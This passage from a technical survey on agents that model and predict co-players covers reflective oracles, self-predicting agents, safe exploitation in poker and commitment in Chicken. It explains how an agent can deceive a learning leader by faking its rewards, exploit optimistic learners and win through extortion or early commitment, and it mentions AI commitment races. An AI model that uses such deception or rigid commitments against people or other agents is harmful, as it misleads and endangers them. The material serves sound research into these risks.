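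Leike and colleagues cite several impossibility results, including one by Nachbar from 1997, that identify properties such a class cannot have all at once. A version for matching pennies shows how richness and optimality can conflict. Suppose a class contains only deterministic policies and includes, for every policy, a spoiler that works out the policy's next move and plays the move that beats it, as the set of all computable deterministic policies does. Suppose also that the class contains a deterministic best response to a prior over the class. The spoiler for this best response then has positive prior probability, so an agent that plays the best response against it has a grain of truth. The agent loses every round and comes to expect these losses. But it could expect to break even by flipping a coin, so its policy is not a best response, which contradicts the assumption.

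*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some very simple games where agents do not know each other's payoffs, the players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty also appears in matching pennies, where an agent that strictly prefers one side will certainly play it, so a co-player that predicts this correctly will win. Two agents can therefore both predict correctly only if both are indifferent between heads and tails.

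### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid these results by letting agents randomise exactly where prediction would otherwise contradict itself. They use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may flip coins and query the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. It also has some freedom when the program might never finish. An oracle that meets these conditions is called reflective.

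Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either fixed answer would be false, because the program outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle picks its answer by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

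Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that approximates one. At stage k, it assigns approximate answers to the first k questions, runs the relevant programs for at most k steps and checks the answers for contradictions. If it cannot extend the answers without a contradiction, it backtracks. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but the procedure cannot determine at any stage how close they are.

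An agent with such an oracle can choose optimally between two actions. Suppose their values lie between 0 and 1, say 0.7 and 0.4. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. It takes the first action if the oracle answers yes, and the second if it answers no. When the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

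The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and so is the Bayesian mixture of all environments that such programs can generate. A prior over this class gives positive probability to environments that contain other agents with priors over the same class, so every agent has its grain of truth. The spoiler argument no longer applies because the best response may be random, and a spoiler can query the probabilities but cannot predict the result of the other agent's coin flip.

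If the agents also know the environment, some policies are best responses to each other after every possible history. If they must learn the environment too, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that they will play best responses. Leike and colleagues construct two Bayesian agents that don't know they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins one third. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern. But each agent is nearly certain, because of its prior, that it would never get another reward if it deviated, so neither does.

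Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while and then draws again, which makes it explore. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this in any computable environment, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1. This guarantee concerns only the rewards still available at the time, so an agent that defects against grim trigger while exploring can still satisfy it by always defecting afterward, which is then optimal.

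### Agents that predict themselves

So far, each agent has predicted the others but treated its own policy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the theoretical paper from November 2025 that argued against the stationarity assumption. Their embedded agent has a prior over "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own policy and its environment, including any co-players. After each step, the agent updates the universes' weights using its own action as well as what it observed.

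An agent can use its own behaviour as evidence about others, because two agents may run on the same base model or may have independently arrived at the same solution to a similar task. Suppose the agent considers 100 policies equally likely for itself and for its co-player, but gives a prior probability of 0.25 to the co-player being an exact copy. It then gives a weight of about 0.0026 to both agents playing a particular policy, compared with 0.0001 if it treated the two policies as independent. The bound on its total prediction loss is the negative logarithm of this weight, so it falls from 13.3 bits to 8.6. Because these are upper bounds, the actual reduction in loss may be smaller. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over its own prior, the agent never predicts worse with linked beliefs than with independent ones.

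They also define a new kind of equilibrium, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including what it infers about the others from its own action, and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, an agent that considers a different action assumes that the others' policies stay the same.

The main theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which agents observe all actions and know their own payoffs. If each agent's prior contains a grain of truth and gives positive probability to every possible history and action, play comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Predictions converge for the same reason as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but the record now includes the agent's predictions of itself. If the agents consider their policies unrelated, the result reduces to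 Kalai and Lehrer's.

One example in the paper shows how such agents can come to cooperate. Two identical agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each caring only about the current round. A round gives 2 to each agent for mutual cooperation and 1 to each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent assigns a prior probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw. An agent cooperates once its probability that the other is a copy exceeds 1/2. If both have defected in every round so far, that probability is α / (α + (1 − α)m), where m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in all of those rounds. The table uses α = 0.25 and illustrative values of m.

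| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability that the co-player is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.53 | Cooperate |

From the third round on, both agents cooperate. If a fifth of the prior belongs to policies that never stop defecting, m cannot fall below 0.2, and the agents cooperate only if α is above 1/6. Otherwise they defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because two identical agents take about half as much information to describe as two different ones of similar complexity.

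The paper also constructs priors that cover every computable universe and still contain a grain of truth. One construction uses reflective oracles, and another uses the reflective universal inductor, which is new and which the paper proves to exist. These agents are an ideal because no computer can weigh all computable universes and the basic version plans over an infinite horizon. The paper also describes agents that plan only one step ahead and rely on self-prediction for everything after that. Predictive Policy Improvement does much the same with a trained network, but the network is not guaranteed to contain a grain of truth. Even the ideal agents have weaker guarantees when they cannot observe everything or do not know their rewards, because false beliefs about untried actions can then persist.

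### Whether one's own action is evidence

An agent that predicts a similar co-player has to decide how far to treat its own choice as evidence about the co-player's. Suppose they play a single round with the payoffs of the running example, and the co-player's action matches the focal agent's with probability q, whichever action the focal agent takes. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by its expected utility given that the agent takes it. Cooperation is then worth 3q, and defection is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q.

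| q | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. In a simultaneous game, the focal agent's action doesn't affect the co-player's move, so the agent uses the same probability p of cooperation for both options. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 1 + 4p, which is always larger, so the agent defects at every q, even 1.

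In a simulator, an evidential calculation adds the focal agent's candidate action to the record and updates the agent's weights on the co-player's possible policies before predicting the co-player's simultaneous move. A causal calculation predicts that move from the old weights. Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential version, partly because it permits more cooperation and partly because it suits current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. An engineer who appends an action to the input and samples what follows is therefore using the evidential calculation, perhaps unintentionally.

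The case for evidential decision theory is clearest when the co-player is an exact copy facing the same situation. The only possible results are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so an agent that compares them chooses to cooperate and earns 3 instead of 1. Meulemans and colleagues also cite thought experiments by the philosopher Ahmed in which causal decision theory, unlike evidential decision theory, leads to choices that are inconsistent over time.

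The causal argument for defecting is that the focal agent cannot change the co-player's move, and would prefer to defect whichever move it saw if it could look before choosing. The two moves can also be correlated because of a source that the focal agent's choice doesn't affect. Suppose an operator sometimes gives both agents a cautious setting that makes them cooperate. If the focal agent cooperates, that is evidence that the co-player has the cautious setting too, but it doesn't cause the co-player to have it.

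A defender of the evidential calculation can reply that an agent which knows its own setting has already used that evidence. Once it takes the setting into account, its action may give it no further evidence about the co-player, and it has to estimate q among agents with the same setting. The same applies to any correlation that comes only from the agents' shared history. This reply doesn't settle the case of exact copies, where the link comes from the decision procedure itself and the two theories still disagree.

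The evidential calculation also has a problem with off-path behaviour. If an agent is certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero, so the data do not determine what defecting would indicate about the other agent's action. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap by considering beliefs in which defection has a small probability that shrinks to zero. If all of that probability is on mutual defection, the agent expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, and cooperation is an equilibrium. If it is all on outcomes where only this agent defects, the agent expects 5, and cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both sets of beliefs are equally consistent with a record of unbroken cooperation.

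In repeated play, the two calculations often agree. Against tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9, cooperating now causes the co-player to cooperate later, which gives a causal reasoner sufficient reason to cooperate. The calculations differ in single encounters and in the last round of a game with a known end, where the choice depends on q. An agent that puts q at 0.9 will cooperate in these cases, and if the co-player reasons causally and defects, the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

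## How errors in the model distort the choice

An agent that misjudges how closely its co-player mirrors it loses 1 point in a single round. In a long game, small errors can lose it much more, because each wrongly predicted move also changes the history the simulator uses for its next prediction.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that after every possible history, the simulator's distribution over the co-player's next action is within ε of the true one in total variation, so it misjudges the probability of any set of actions by at most ε. Suppose also that the focal agent knows the rules of the environment and the rewards, which lie between 0 and r_max. We can then bound the error in a policy's value in four steps.

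1. Run the policy against the real co-player and against the simulator side by side. As long as the two games have the same history, we can match their random draws so that they diverge with probability at most ε in each round.
2. The probability that they have diverged by the nth round is therefore at most nε.
3. Until they diverge, both games give the same rewards. Afterwards, the rewards can differ by up to r_max per round.
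4. The nth round has weight γ^(n−1), so the total error is at most

   ε · r_max · (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = ε · r_max / (1 − γ)².

In the running example, with r_max = 5, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5 on a scale from 0 to 50. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 500 on a scale from 0 to 500, so it guarantees nothing.

The square appears because an error can occur in any round and affect all the rounds that follow. Suppose the focal agent always cooperates and its simulator predicts a total of 30. If the real co-player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds but otherwise cooperates, the agent gets 29.7 on average. If the co-player has the same 1 per cent chance of defecting but never cooperates again after its first defection, the agent gets 27.2 on average. In both cases, the simulator's probability for the co-player's next move can be within 0.01 of the true probability after every history.

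An agent that uses the model to choose a policy can fall short of the best policy by twice the bound, or 10, since the model may overrate the chosen policy by 5 and underrate the best one by 5. A single defection against tit-for-tat loses the agent only 0.7. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.7, ε would have to be 0.0007 or less.

### Accuracy on past play

This bound, like Liu and colleagues' bound for negotiations, requires the model to be accurate after every history, but the focal agent can measure accuracy only on histories that have occurred. For example, if the other agent plays grim trigger and both agents have always cooperated, a model that predicts unconditional cooperation fits the record perfectly. Using that model, the focal agent would calculate the value of constant defection as 50 instead of 14.

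Even when the record has some variety, a low average error can be misleading. Suppose 1 per cent of the recorded rounds follow a defection by the focal agent, and the model is wrong in all of those and right in all the others. Its average error is 0.01, but if the agent always defected, the model would be wrong in nearly every round. The average weights errors in each situation by how often that situation arose under the old policy, when they should be weighted by how often it would arise under the new one.

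Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, measured this effect in two-player limit Texas Hold'em poker. They modelled Orange, an overly aggressive program, from a million games. When Orange had played these games against itself, the model was useless for computing the kind of counter-strategy they were testing. Orange never reached large parts of the game in self-play, so the model defaulted to always calling there. A million games against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and calls or raises at random, gave a much better model because Orange faced far more situations.

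### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Even if a model overestimates policies no more often than it underestimates them, the policy the agent selects is likely to be overestimated. Suppose a familiar policy is worth 24 and the model estimates its value correctly. Nine untried policies are each worth 20, but the model's estimate for each is either 15 or 25, with equal probability and independently of the others. The agent keeps the familiar policy only if the model underestimates all nine untried ones, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening. Otherwise, the agent picks a policy with an estimated value of 25 and an actual value of 20.

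The more candidate policies an agent tests, the more likely it is to choose one whose value it has greatly overestimated. More rollouts don't help when the error is in the simulator, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. An agent avoids this bias if it starts from a correct prior and averages over all the strategies consistent with its data, because its estimates then account for uncertainty about which strategy is correct, while estimates from a single fitted model do not.

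Johanson and Bowling saw the same pattern with Orange. As they made their counter-strategies rely more on the model, the counter-strategies kept doing better against the model but eventually did much worse against the real Orange. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, relying more on the model made the counter-strategies less profitable and easier to exploit.

### A strategy missing from the list

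A Bayesian agent averages only over the candidate strategies it has considered. The agent that gave tit-for-tat a probability of 0.9 and always cooperate 0.1 chose the probe (defecting once, then cooperating), which it valued at 31.2. If its co-player is actually playing grim trigger, which it had not considered, the probe earns at most 13.1.

| Round | Agent's move | Agent's prediction | Co-player's move | Agent's reward |
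|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Cooperation, for certain | Cooperate | 5 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defection, with probability 0.9 | Defect | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperation, for certain | Defect | 0 |

After round 2, the agent is certain that it faces tit-for-tat. After round 3, both candidates have probability zero and Bayes' rule no longer gives an answer. If the agent defects from then on, its total is 12.3.

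Allowing each candidate a 1 per cent chance of a mistake in every round keeps Bayes' rule working but makes the result worse. After round 2, the agent is still almost certain that the co-player is playing tit-for-tat. From then on, the agent cooperates and the co-player defects. Each defection is equally unlikely under both candidates, so their relative weights stay the same. The agent treats every defection as another mistake, keeps cooperating for a reward of 0, and ends with a total of 5.

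An agent can detect that its list of candidates is incomplete by tracking how much probability they gave to what happened. Three such accidents in a row have a probability of one in a million under these candidates, so observing them strongly suggests that one is missing, but by then grim trigger has already ended cooperation.

### Restricted Nash response

Most safeguards against a wrong model were developed for zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees the game's value v. A policy's exploitability is how far its expected payoff falls below v against the worst possible co-player.

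Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, compute a response to a co-player that follows the model σ with probability p and is otherwise free to do its worst. In a zero-sum game, this restricted Nash response maximises

p · U(π, σ) + (1 − p) · [the lowest U(π, σ′) over all strategies σ′].

At p = 0 the restricted response is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For p above 0, no policy does better against the model without being more exploitable. A policy that did would have a higher first term and a second term at least as high, so the restricted response would not be the maximum.

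In matching pennies, if the model predicts that the co-player always plays heads, the focal agent's restricted response is a coin flip for p below 1/2 and constant heads for p above it. Suppose instead that the agent follows the prediction with probability λ and otherwise flips a coin. It averages λ if the prediction is right and −λ if it is exactly wrong. Knowing the truth would have earned it 1 in either case, so it falls short by 1 − λ when the prediction is right and by 1 + λ when it is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy in this game can reduce one shortfall without increasing the other.

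In poker the trade-off is much more favourable. Johanson and colleagues built a counter-strategy to each of seven programs, choosing p so that each counter-strategy was exploitable for about 100 millibets per hand (a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet). They then played each counter-strategy against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy. The table shows the results for two of the models, including each counter-strategy's average against the seven opponents it was not designed for.

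| Policy | Against PsOpti4 | Against the seven others | Against A60 | Against the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 36 | 59 | 93 | 51 |
| Restricted response to the program in question | 85 | 37 | 582 | 7 |
| Best response to the program in question | 137 | −167 | 2,170 | −472 |

A60 is so weak that the best response to it wins nearly three times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. Yet the best responses to the six other programs all lost to A60.

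We can use these figures to estimate how reliable a model has to be. Suppose the opponent is PsOpti4 with probability q and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other seven. The restricted response is the best of the three policies when q is between about 0.31 and 0.80. The equilibrium strategy earns more below that range, and the best response earns more above it.

In another test, Johanson and colleagues let a program choose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands, based on how well each was doing. Against two opponents that had not been used to build the counter-strategies, the program earned more than the equilibrium strategy when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose among best responses. Each restricted response took less than a day to compute on the hardware of the time.

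### Trusting the model where there are data

A single p applies equally to situations that the focal agent has seen a thousand times and ones it has never seen. Johanson and Bowling's data biased response sets the trust in each situation separately. In one version, if the agent has observed the co-player n times in a situation, it predicts

n/(n + s) · [observed frequencies] + s/(n + s) · [the worst strategy for the agent].

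With s = 1, the data in a situation get a weight of 0.9 after nine observations and a weight of zero when there are none. This resembles the counting model with its positive starting counts, except that an adversary chooses those counts. Johanson and Bowling prove that the resulting policy has the best worst-case value over all priors whose starting counts in each situation add up to at most s.

Against Orange, this version did not overfit even when the researchers put no further cap on trust in the model. A variant with full trust in the model after one observation did overfit. Another version, in which trust rose linearly over the first ten observations, produced useful counter-strategies from self-play records. With only 100 or 1,000 games, it gained very little but did no worse than the equilibrium strategy.

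### Risking only what the co-player has given away

Restricted responses accept some worst-case loss from the start. By contrast, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) presents algorithms for repeated games that, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), never let the focal agent's expected payoff fall below the value of the game, v. The algorithms rely on "gifts", mistakes by the opponent that give the focal agent more than v even while it plays an equilibrium strategy.

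We can describe the principle as an account k that starts at 0. In each round, the agent plays the best response to its model among the policies with exploitability of at most k. After seeing the co-player's action b, it updates the account:

k ← k + u(π, b) − v,

where u(π, b) is the expected payoff of its policy π against b. The policy can lose at most k relative to v, so the account never becomes negative, and the agent's expected total over T rounds is at least vT, however wrong the model is.

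In the version of matching pennies where the co-player has a third action that always gives the focal agent 1, the agent starts by flipping a coin. If the co-player plays the third action, the account rises to 1, and the agent can risk playing heads with certainty in the next round if its model predicts heads. If the prediction is wrong and the co-player plays tails, the agent loses 1 and the account returns to 0. Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, because a coin flip averages 0 against every action. The account therefore stays at 0, and the agent has to keep flipping coins even against a co-player that always plays heads.

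*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) reports a similar result in repeated zero-sum games, using a different method that combines regret minimisation with minimax play. The method exploits weak strategies with essentially no expected risk.

### Checking the policy instead of the model

An agent can also derive a policy from its model and then check how exploitable that policy is. Li and Huang (2026) do this in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* for poker-like games small enough to search completely.

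1. The agent counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations and computes a confidence interval for each frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them.
2. If an interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium frequency, the agent adds the smallest deviation consistent with the data to its model.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
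4. It calculates what a perfect adversary would win against each candidate, and plays only candidates whose exploitability is within a fixed budget.

The calculation in step 4 does not use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's gains but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. This limit holds even if the opponent knows the agent's policy and is trying to deceive the agent.

Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table gives averages over 24 scripted opponents, measured in the last fifth of 800 hands.

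| Method | Gain per hand over equilibrium | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Equilibrium until test bets prove profitable, then full best response | 0.034 | No limit |

The check took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute each restricted response. The larger drawback is that the agent must play the equilibrium until it has observed enough evidence of a weakness. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 requires on the order of a thousand observations, but 800 hands provide only tens for each group of situations. With a more sensitive detector, the method found something to exploit after 800 hands in 1 of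 the 12 opponents that deviated slightly everywhere, and after 5,000 hands in 7 of them. In a larger version of the game, three opponents each made a serious mistake in a rare situation. A best response would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each, but the method gained nothing in 800 hands.

The method also needs an accurate equilibrium strategy to fall back on, which is unavailable in most large games. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues point out that strategies in such games may be exploitable even when they are not designed to exploit anyone. They therefore consider the traditional standard of safety too strict and propose a looser one, called adaptation safety.

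### Guarantees outside zero-sum games

In a general game, the counterpart of v is the security value, the highest average reward an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) combines it with two other requirements for two-player games. After an initial period of experimentation, a learning algorithm should meet all three to within any chosen margin ε, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

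- Against any co-player from a chosen target class, it averages at least the value of the best response minus ε.
- Against a copy of itself, it reaches an outcome that cannot be improved for one agent without making the other worse off.
- Against anyone else, it averages at least the security value minus ε.

Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* gives an algorithm for co-players that react only to the last k rounds. The algorithm first tries to teach the co-player a mutually beneficial arrangement and records how the co-player reacts. If the reactions fit this class of co-player, the algorithm plays a best response to them. Whenever its average reward falls below the security value, it switches to the policy that guarantees that value. The experimentation period grows exponentially with k, because the algorithm has to sample the histories the co-player might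 react to.

These guarantees offer little protection in the running example. The security value of the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1 per round, which the agent can get by always defecting. Powers and Shoham acknowledge that no learner can do as well as possible against both an opponent that plays grim trigger and one that always cooperates. One of their solutions requires only that the learner earn the best average still attainable after its experiments. Like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, this allows an agent to defect against grim trigger, lose its cooperation, and then earn 1 per round.

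The criterion also uses average rewards over a long game, so rewards lost in the initial period don't count. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 places 65 per cent of the total weight on the first ten rounds, so a guarantee that begins after several hundred rounds is almost worthless to it. Powers and Shoham's experiments have a similar limitation, because the reported results cover only the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds.

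Restricted responses can also be adapted to general games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests assuming that each co-player follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response in its own interest. For two-player games, Damer and Gini give the agent two settings: how confident it is in the prediction and how much risk it will tolerate.

### Pessimistic values and ensembles

A pessimistic agent keeps a set of strategies that the co-player might be using and gives each policy the lowest value it has against any of them:

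L(π) = the lowest U(π, σ) over all σ in the set.

If the set contains the true strategy, every policy is worth at least its pessimistic value, so the agent can no longer be misled by overestimates of bad policies. The policy it chooses falls short of the best one by at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its pessimistic value. In the example of the ten policies above, an agent that knows the nine uncertain estimates may be off by 5 would value each of those policies at 10 or 20 and keep the familiar policy at 24.

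The right degree of pessimism depends on which strategies are in the set. If the set contains tit-for-tat, always cooperate and grim trigger, constant cooperation has a pessimistic value of 30, constant defection 14 and the probe at most 13.1. The agent cooperates and never experiments, so it earns 20 less than it could have if the co-player would have tolerated constant defection. If the set also includes always defect, the value of constant cooperation drops to 0 and that of tit-for-tat to 9, so the agent defects in every round to secure 10. A pessimistic agent therefore needs data that narrow the set before it can do better than its security value. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, by Wang, Boularias and colleagues, uses a set that contains the true strategy with high probability, and its method's expected payoff is above the minimax value with high probability.

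An agent that uses neural simulators can train several networks on different samples of the record and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. It then ranks policies by the average value across the networks minus a multiple of the spread. Training and rollouts take N times as much compute with N networks. The method has no guarantee if the networks share an error, which is likely where none of them has data. For example, five networks trained on unbroken cooperation may all predict that the co-player will tolerate a defection.

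### When modelling pays

The potential gain from a model depends first on how badly the co-player plays. Li and Huang also tested their method in Liar's Dice against twelve opponents that an equilibrium-finding algorithm had trained for different lengths of time. As training increased, the gain available to a perfect best response fell from 0.48 to 0.03 chips per hand. Their method gained an average of 0.0065 chips per hand and came out ahead against 11 of the 12 opponents.

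When the focal agent cannot see everything, a model may also supply missing information. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027; released October 2026) tested this in a game where two agents compete for food on an 11×11 grid and can see only 2 or 5 cells around them. One learner received a map of probabilities from a network that predicted where the opponent was heading. The other was the same learner without the map.

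Both learners trained against an opponent that goes for the nearest food it expects to reach first. They later also faced an opponent that picks food at random and a tracker that sees the whole grid and takes the food nearest the learner. The table shows how many more items the learner with the model collected on a map with seven scattered items, where equally good players get 3.5 each. "Blanked" means the researchers replaced the prediction with zeros after training.

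| Opponent | Sight 2 | Sight 2, blanked | Sight 5 | Sight 5, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest food (used in training) | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random food | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against opponents looking for food but made no clear difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the learner doesn't know where a food-seeker is heading, but it already knows the tracker is heading for the learner's own position. On a second map with five items close together, the model's advantage was small wherever the learner without it trained successfully, because losing one item matters little when another is nearby.

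These results come from training that updates value estimates from three steps of rewards at a time. With one-step updates, learners without the model often trained badly and some failed almost completely, while those with the model never did. The model's advantage on the scattered map then reached 1.50 items at a sight of 5, and 0.84 of that remained after blanking. Much of the benefit in those cases came from steadier training, and the trained policy kept that benefit without the predictions.

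A simpler aid, a map of where food and the opponent were likely to be, could provide much of the model's benefit. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both learners this map, the model's advantage against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 at a sight of 5, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 at a sight of 2.

With three training runs per setting, several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, including the +0.31 against the random food-seeker. The prediction network also received a history of observations that the other learner did not, so some of the gain may come from memory rather than from modelling the opponent. Blanking the map gives the learner an input that did not appear in training, which could lower its score even if the predictions were useless.

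## Manipulation, commitment and conflict between predicting agents

The safeguards in the previous section protect an agent whose model is wrong by accident. A co-player that knows the focal agent is modelling it can deliberately make the model inaccurate, or exploit the model when it is accurate.

### Teaching the modeller a false model

In the following game, the focal agent announces a probability x of playing Top, and the co-player then chooses its best reply. The focal agent's reward is listed first.

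| | Co-player plays Left | Co-player plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent plays Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| Focal agent plays Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |

Left gives the co-player 1 − x and Right gives it 0.2, so it plays Left as long as x is at most 0.8, assuming it breaks ties in the focal agent's favor. The focal agent therefore does best by committing to x = 0.8, which gives it 0.8 and the co-player 0.2.

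Suppose the focal agent doesn't know the co-player's rewards and has to infer them from its replies. The co-player can behave as if Right were worth 0.9, playing Left only when x is at most 0.1. The focal agent then commits to x = 0.1 and earns 0.1, while the co-player earns 0.9. The focal agent's model predicts every reply correctly, so checking its accuracy would not expose the deception. The co-player does give up some reward during the learning phase. At x = 0.5, for example, it has to play Right and earn 0.2, when it would have earned 0.5 from Left.

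The example adapts one from *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which also shows how far such deception can go. A co-player can lead the focal agent to any outcome that gives the focal agent at least its security value, and to no other.

1. The co-player picks a target, which consists of a commitment x by the focal agent and its own reply j.
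2. It replies with j to every commitment under which j gives the focal agent no more than the target does.
3. To every other commitment, it replies with whichever of its remaining actions is worst for the focal agent. No commitment guarantees more than the security value, and j would give more than that here, so one of the remaining actions must hold the focal agent to the security value or less.
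4. The focal agent therefore finds no commitment better than the target. If the target were worth less than the security value, it could do better by playing the policy that guarantees that value.
5. These replies might not fit any possible set of rewards, which could give the deception away. Birmpas and colleagues prove that some invented reward table always leads the focal agent to the same target, and they show how to construct one in polynomial time.

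The co-player can find its most profitable target by solving one linear program for each of its actions. In the example, Right always gives the focal agent a payoff of 0, so the security value is 0 and the co-player can induce any outcome.

This theorem concerns a focal agent that assumes the replies are truthful. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies one that expects deception. The co-player can imitate any of several types, each with its own rewards, and the focal agent chooses its policy expecting the co-player to pick the imitation that benefits the co-player most. The focal agent cannot always do as well as it would against a truthful co-player, but it no longer optimises against rewards the co-player is only pretending to have.

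Agents that merely average past rewards can be tricked in a similar way. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) considers a learner that follows the UCB rule, which favours actions with a high average reward and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The other agent first rewards one action to raise its average, then changes its behaviour to exploit the learner's preference for that action. The paper proves that, in a specific class of games, this earns more than the Stackelberg value, which is the most that an openly announced strategy can earn.

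### Rewarding whoever commits first

An agent with a perfectly accurate model can still do badly if it always plays the best response to its prediction. The standard example is Chicken, the game of the two oncoming drivers, here with the payoffs that Clifton uses:

| | Co-player swerves | Co-player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Focal agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

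If the focal agent in Chicken expects the co-player to go straight with probability p, swerving is worth −p and going straight is worth 1 − 11p, so swerving is better whenever p is above 0.1. A co-player that visibly throws out its steering wheel raises p to 1, so the focal agent swerves and the co-player gets its preferred outcome. This works only if the focal agent sees the gesture and responds to it. Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma also exploits a focal agent that responds to what it predicts the co-player will do.

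But both agents can reason this way. Suppose that they decide simultaneously whether to lock their steering wheels, and that an agent swerves if its wheel is unlocked and goes straight if it is locked. Each agent gets 0 if neither locks and −10 if both do. If only one locks, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. This is Chicken again, so being able to commit has only moved the conflict to an earlier stage. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each locks its wheel with probability 0.1, they crash 1 per cent of the time, and each averages −0.1.

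Clifton warns that AI systems or their overseers may want to make such commitments as early as possible, which Kokotajlo named a "commitment race" in 2019. Transparency could help or hurt. A country that monitors its rival may discover a doomsday device while it is still being built, but monitoring also gives the rival a way to make its threat known.

An agent that commits early also does so with little data, when its model of the co-player is most likely to be misspecified. Suppose the focal agent believes its co-player will yield with probability 0.95. The expected utility of locking the wheel then appears to be 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If the true probability is 0.8, it is actually 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, less than the focal agent would get by swerving against a co-player that always goes straight.

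In a repeated game the loss grows, because an agent that has bound itself cannot use what it learns. With γ = 0.9 and a co-player that never yields, a focal agent that goes straight once, crashes and then swerves forever gets −10 − 9 = −19, while one that has bound itself to go straight forever gets −100. An escape clause would limit the loss but weaken the threat, because a co-player that knows the focal agent will relent after one crash can hold out and get −10 + 9 = −1, which is better than the −10 it would get by yielding forever.

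*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks it surveys. Its main example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. The system made retaliation credible but left little chance to call off a launch once it was triggered. The report also describes an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

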